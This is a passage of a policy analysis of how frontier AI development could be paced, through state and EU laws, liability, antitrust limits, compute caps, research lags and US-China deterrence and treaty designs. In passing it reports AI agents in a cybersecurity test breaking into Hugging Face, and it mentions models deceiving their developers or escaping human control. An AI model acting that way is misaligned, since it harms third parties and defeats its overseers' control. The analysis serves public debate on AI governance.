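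Rules can also favor large companies because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose every developer had to pay $5 million for an audit. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Limiting the audit requirement to developers of the most capable models would remove most of this burden from small companies.

Slowing the frontier would help smaller companies by giving them time to catch up. The charge of capture is therefore stronger against costly checks that apply to everyone than against limits on the leaders. The charge also concerns motives and profits, which do not determine whether a rule reduces danger. A sincere pledge could achieve nothing, and a safety rule that made Anthropic richer could still prevent a catastrophe.

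The leaders could still profit from slowing down together. Like members of a cartel, they would spend less on training and could charge customers for existing models for longer. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such arrangements between competitors, and Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Each company can lawfully announce its own delay, as Anthropic did. A joint promise not to train more capable models would slow the race more, but it would also expose the companies to greater legal risk.

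## Domestic law as the enforcer among developers

AI companies can shame a rival that breaks a promise, but a government can fine it or keep its models off the market. American state laws so far require developers to publish plans, report accidents and, in one state, submit to audits, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### How a government changes the game

A government that detects a breach with probability q and imposes a penalty F deters the breach when

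qF > T − C.

With the payoffs of developers A and B (C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and S = 0.6), a penalty that a company has an even chance of escaping must exceed 1.4 to deter defection.

A law also makes it safer to comply, because it binds the rival too. Suppose the government finds every breach halfway through the year and makes the offender hold back for the remaining half. A developer that complied while its rival cheated would then get 1.55 instead of 0.6. The cheater would gain only 0.35, so half the fine would be enough to deter cheating.

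Governments can demand records that competitors would never show one another, which raises q. But a higher q achieves little if F is close to zero, as it is under the White House Accord. Karpf makes this objection to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), since banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them severely.

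### Whether a fine can deter

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Suppose Anthropic could release a model a week early by skipping a safety test that its own published rules required, and that this raised its revenue for the week by 1%, or $13 million. If the state had an even chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $26 million to deter the company.

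Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that had spent $1 billion on compute for a model could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first violation, which would easily have deterred the breach in the example.

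Blocking a release can cost a company even more. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, each month of delay would cost it about $570 million. With a 50% chance of detection, a one-month block would deter any breach worth less than about $280 million. But the company could still use the blocked model to help build the next one, so blocking releases restrains competition for customers more than competition in research.

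The company must also expect the government to use the power. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as its developer, and they would lobby to keep it available. A threat to block a model before its release is easier to believe.

### What current laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with every new frontier model they release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

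New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is weaker than a license because the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new state office can make further rules, so these duties may grow.

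Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" (quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025). The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

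| Law | In force | Main requirements | Does it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published plans, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published plans, incident reports, registration | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Only indirectly, by keeping a model off the European market |

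The California and New York laws make some voluntary promises enforceable, because a developer that ignores its own framework can face a fine. If a company's framework included a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, the state could enforce it. But the company could remove the pledge, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The two laws also leave out many models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used too little compute to count as frontier models, so Anthropic does not have to publish the reports that the laws require for frontier models, though it may do so anyway. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of them.

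The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. An incident counts if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage), or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of such harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in, one of the year's most serious AI accidents, unless the agents' conduct met the deception clause.

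Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, and their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, but the White House may still oppose them.

### Lawsuits after an accident

Courts can punish a developer even if no AI law forbids what it did. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state says was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to fear accidents that the reporting laws do not cover.

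Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability alongside new regulation. He argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. He also thinks liability alone would not make AI safe.

Liability deters catastrophes poorly, partly because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it would take the risk for any gain above that. Liability works better for accidents that a company could survive, such as a break-in at another firm.

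Lawsuits also take years, and a developer that gained a decisive lead in the meantime might not care about the verdict.

### What competitors may agree on by themselves

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by their effects on competition. A joint promise not to train more capable models could look like a limit on output, since each company would be agreeing not to offer a better product.

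The US has applied antitrust law to research before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies would be delaying a dangerous product rather than a protective one, but good intentions are an unreliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

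Companies can still publish safety research together, develop common tests and warn one another about attacks, provided they do not use these contacts to divide the market or fix prices. They can also lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defense.

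The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on are therefore legally safest if a government requires or approves them. That would also provide the enforcement that a private agreement lacks.

### Laws that would limit the pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out how to pace AI development, policymakers will eventually adopt a flawed method. Most detailed proposals would limit how companies use their compute or which models they use for research, or would require them to show that their work is safe.

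AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and then give the results to its rivals.

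Companies might still get around the rule. For example, a company could sell another firm access to its model, and that firm could use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, perhaps at 15%, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. Companies would first publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, which would be useful even before any cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year.

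A lag would let developers use only older models for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month lag from the end of training, much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants initially. A lag should appeal even to people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research, because if they are right, a company will lose little by using an older model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits.

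The government could also limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 42%. Per hour, the limit is about 14,000 times the risk of catastrophic failure that American aviation rules allow an aircraft. AI Futures Project admits that the limit is enormously high, but thinks companies might still struggle to meet it.

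In theory, a risk limit is the best of these designs, because a company that found a safer method could move faster. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that it would fail in practice. The limit would rely on safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their models will not cause harm or escape control, and Westover says nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerous model. Auditors under pressure to approve models would probably approve unsafe ones. The limit might also take effect too late, because it would slow developers only when danger was already close.

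Amodei's proposals mix these approaches. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of models that failed tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. By November he wanted the government to have the power to block training and internal use too, which would stop a company from building on a model it could not sell. He would also block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers compute caps to these thresholds but supports the power to block, arguing that companies should not judge their own risks.

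The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and giving companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. Waiting for evidence of danger avoids slowing harmless work, but it has the same weakness as a safety case, because the danger could arrive before the evidence.

A numerical rule has a clear advantage for deterrence. An auditor who finds that a company spent 30% of its compute on capabilities research under a 15% cap has found a breach. But if two experts estimated a company's monthly risk at 0.5% and 2%, a court would have trouble deciding whether the company had broken the law.

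### Whether the government would enforce the rules well

Companies may capture their regulators, who rely on them for information and compete with them for skilled staff. Capture is a bigger problem for safety cases than for compute limits, because approval of a safety case depends on an assessor's judgment. A government could also abuse a vague standard to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies to every company equally, and that bribery would be easier to prove under such a limit because a breach would be clearer.

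Legislation is slow compared with AI development. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and three months of AI progress can now matter a great deal. A nine-month lag needs less updating than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the lag moves with the frontier while the threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the waiting period without going back to Congress.

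A company might move its research to avoid a law. New York's act covers models that developers train, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so a company that moved its data centers but kept its New York customers would still have to comply. A national cap on research would need a similar rule, under which a company could sell models in the United States only if auditors could check its compute everywhere. A company could then avoid the cap only by giving up its American customers.

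A company's hidden internal use of a model is harder to control than its release. SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a model, but a company can use an unreleased model for months and send the state only confidential summaries of the risk. Auditors inside the company and employees who report violations could help. AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because the company could wipe their memories after an inspection. This might reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, if the government could trust that nobody had tampered with the auditors.

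### When a foreign rival keeps racing

The most serious objection is that a law that makes American developers safer could make the world more dangerous. Gan simulates a leading country that slows down while a follower races. Some results depend on whether the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists can then stop the other from causing a catastrophe.

| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish can stop the other | Global risk if it cannot |
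|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on models used for research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag would lower the risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively, if there were no foreign rival. With a foreign rival, they raise the risk because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. This lets the follower, which has done less effective safety research, catch up. The compute rule spreads the delay more evenly and leads to more safety work.

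These figures are illustrative, like Gan's other results, and the 75% is AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan also keeps the ceiling fixed, whereas AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up. The ranking is still a good reason to test any domestic rule against a rival that ignores it.

Supporters of domestic pacing reply that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Gan's model already includes this effect. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues instead that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research. If so, China might catch up more slowly than Gan assumes, and the United States could slow down for longer before China caught up.

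Even then, a stricter rule is not always safer. If the leader in Gan's simulation cuts capabilities research from 5% of its compute to 0.85%, it still finishes first, but barely. Global risk rises from 41% to 67%, and almost all of it comes from the follower.

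## Agreement and enforcement between the United States and China

The United States and China can each bind their own developers by law, but no court or regulator can punish either government for breaking a promise to the other. If the two governments agreed to limit AI, each would have to penalize the other's violations itself.

### What can take the place of an enforcer

A government that discovers a breach has four main ways to respond.

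| Response | What it costs the offender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | The benefits of joint restraint | Fails if the offender is already too far ahead |
| Sanctions and tariffs | Trade and investment | Also hurt the country that imposes them |
| Cutting off chips | Compute for future training | Leaves the offender the chips it already has |
| Disabling the project | Months of work, or the data center itself | Could start a war |

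Resuming the race is the most credible threat against a breach, because in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Trade penalties are less credible. The Trump administration halted planned sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks to protect a trade truce, and it might also withhold penalties after a breach of an AI agreement. Sabotage is the most dangerous response, but the only one that could destroy a lead the offender had already won.

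### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence through sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence would face covert interference, then open cyberattacks, and eventually missile strikes on its data centers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would be tempted to attack such projects anyway, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival. Clear warnings and inspections would make such attacks less likely to lead to war.

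The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates that a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is negligible and D is 100, the prize must exceed 900 when π is 10%, but only 11 when π is 90%. The paper argues that AI offers no such protection, because a country that lost the race to AGI could not strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since rivals would disable a project before its owner could finish it. But they would then have to find the project and stop it in time.

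A rival's race to superintelligence may be difficult to detect. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for such a race and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company work with much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

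Rivals also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the trigger, which they say would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with the clear red line of a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that companies will hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival might never find one step that justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a rival could easily miss the automation of another tenth of AI research, which is less visible than a national blackout caused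 by a cyberattack.

A state that finds the project may still be unable to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies have poor security. MIRI replies that developers who noticed sabotage could go back to a saved copy of their model. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better defenses would eventually leave missiles as the only effective threat, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. A government that wants MAIM to work therefore has a reason to leave its own data centers vulnerable, although this also makes its models easier to steal.

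Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. The payoffs of A and B show when this is right. Suppose both are holding back, A starts a secret project, and successful sabotage returns A to joint restraint but wastes the extra 0.6 it spent. A then gets 1.9 if the sabotage works and 3.2 if it fails, compared with 2.5 for complying. The threat deters A only if sabotage works at least 54% of the time. If A lost nothing when its project was sabotaged, even a 99% chance of sabotage succeeding would not deter it.

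Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful, because a determined racer would have to spend heavily on defense, which would reveal its intentions. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, not from MAIM. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, but a poor one to someone who prefers a treaty. They argue against relying on a treaty alone because wary rivals would not accept a treaty they could not enforce, so they see threats as a route to agreement.

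In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months, assuming the United States is in the lead. The figure combines three probabilities. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to cause such a delay, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but if they are roughly right, MAIM is mainly a danger to manage.

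Other researchers propose making it less frightening to fall behind. A country that could survive losing the race would have less reason to race or to attack the winner. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough that a rival could not expect an overwhelming advantage from reaching AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

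### A halt enforced by a coalition

MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Researchers at the institute later drafted a treaty that does this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it.

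Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²².

The treaty would also ban research toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today, and the run would not need anyone's approval. A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.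 Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This may be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, then impose sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage their AI projects. This would work best against smaller countries. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would have to lead the response, again with sabotage as the last resort. The treaty would at least give that country a clearer threshold for responding, since a forbidden training run is easier to define than a bid for dominance.

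Scher and colleagues concede that secret state projects, countries that don't join or a new kind of AI that needs few chips could defeat their proposed treaty, and that a country could break out faster if chips stay in use than if they were destroyed. Their draft concentrates on training new models, but they say a treaty must also control how people use existing ones once AI can substantially automate AI research. This weakness has become more important since they wrote because, by Davidson's account, AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of research. A treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls.

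### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different design in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project believes it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in the late 2020s. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move almost all of them to data centers that both sides audit. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work on alignment and other problems before going further.

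| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed below a ceiling that rises over time |
| Research | Ban on work toward superintelligence | Companies publish their methods |
| Chips | Monitored wherever more than 16 are together | Nearly all in jointly audited data centers |
| Last resort | Disrupting the offender's project | Disabling or destroying data centers |
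| Duration | Until it is safe to continue, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |

The two designs differ most in how they handle hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that each might use the rest to cheat. In three months, a government with 100,000 hidden H100s could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 300 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

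A secret project could slowly overtake everyone else under a complete halt, but under Plan A it would have to overtake legal models that were also improving and had far more chips. Alexander reports an estimate that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But letting the legal models improve makes an open breach more dangerous, because the side that broke the agreement would start with better models and many more chips.

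Plan A proposes what AI blogger Buteau calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The two countries would build the largest data centers where each could disable or destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. One reader of the plan doubted that markets would welcome data centers in Mongolia within range of Chinese bombs. The arrangement resembles MAIM, except that both countries would accept the vulnerability in advance and know where the targets were. Each would still need to trust the other not to strike first over a misunderstanding.

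Another reader proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, including the machines that make the chips and the machines that make those machines. If the deal then failed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, leaving plenty of time to respond. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would gain more from its chips if nobody else had any.

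Plan A also moves quickly because the team behind it expects the deal to weaken. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual team members give the whole plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that the team puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%. That is about 0.5% a month, far below the 9% a month that A and B could tolerate when a breach went unanswered for a year. Two governments could therefore keep the agreement while expecting it to end someday. A predictable end would be more dangerous, and Gan's model suggests that inspections could stop deterring a breach well before a five-year pause was over.

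Friedman's main criticism is that the plan assumes the political change it needs. Alexander admits that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, but says China's decisions are meant to be believable. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The United States would be giving up a lead, so its consent is harder to explain than China's.

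### Where the two governments stand

President Trump's recent statements about restricting AI have been mixed. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Taken literally, his condition about China rules out one-sided restraint but not a limit that binds both countries.

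An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that at least some Chinese officials have considered the danger, but it doesn't commit the government to any action. The news site ifeng reported that China's planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such laws could help China make its own companies comply with an agreement.

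The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Both would have to give up much more to accept a limit on AI training.

### Whether chip controls make a deal more likely

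A new American rule took effect on the same day that Trump spoke to foreign leaders. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

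The rule could help the United States negotiate, because China would have more to gain from a deal that froze the gap between them or restored its access to chips. A country with A's payoffs would no longer be tempted to cheat if regaining access was worth more than 0.7 to it and cheating meant losing that access. But this works only if the United States is willing to lift the controls, since China gains nothing by complying if they stay in place either way. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill, and a president cannot trade away controls set by law as easily as those set by regulation.

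In Gan's model, a longer American lead could make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. It could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep them behind permanently, and they might then see an offer of joint limits as another way to hold them back.

The controls may also make an agreement harder to verify. Both treaty designs rely on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips and keeping records of who bought them. Inspectors would have to find smuggled chips without those records. The controls also give China a strong reason to expand its own production, and the United States would then need access to Chinese factories and their records. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so American leverage is large for now. It will shrink as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to offer a trade soon.

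### When adversaries sign

The political prospects look poor, but the history of arms control suggests they can change quickly. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, roughly seven a decade, and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes rivals less certain about each other. New leaders, changes of government and public unrest can have this effect, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

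Rivals that expect cheating usually sign nothing. They may risk an agreement with intensive monitoring if they become less sure that the other side will cheat. Under the payoffs of A and B, a government that signs and complies gains 1.5 compared with a race if its rival also complies, and loses 0.4 if the rival cheats. Signing is therefore worthwhile if the government thinks its rival is at least 21% likely to comply, so it doesn't need to trust its rival or even think compliance more likely than not. A government that was 90% sure that its rival would cheat would refuse, but it would accept if it became only 50% sure.

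Vaynman opens with the example of the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm election meant for American policy. American officials were equally unsure about the new Soviet leaders. The two countries signed the treaty a year later. China's leaders may soon face similar uncertainty, with Democrats about to take control of Congress and the president's tone on AI shifting.

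Governments may not take the opportunity that uncertainty creates. The agreements that Vaynman expects between distrustful rivals need intensive monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman found that states often cannot safely accept. Political change can also destroy an agreement, as it did when Japan's Fleet Faction gained power.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that leaders must first see failure to agree as dangerous. The Cuban Missile Crisis made them see this danger with nuclear weapons, and Weisiger saw nothing comparable in recent years. AI has not yet alarmed the White House in this way. Trump called the risks a hoax two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Weisiger adds that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues. If an American president pressed for an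 AI deal, China might ask for concessions on trade or Taiwan.

Disputes over other matters can also end existing agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier amid the conflict over Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise end an agreement on AI, and it would do more damage because factories there make most of the chips that inspectors would need to track.
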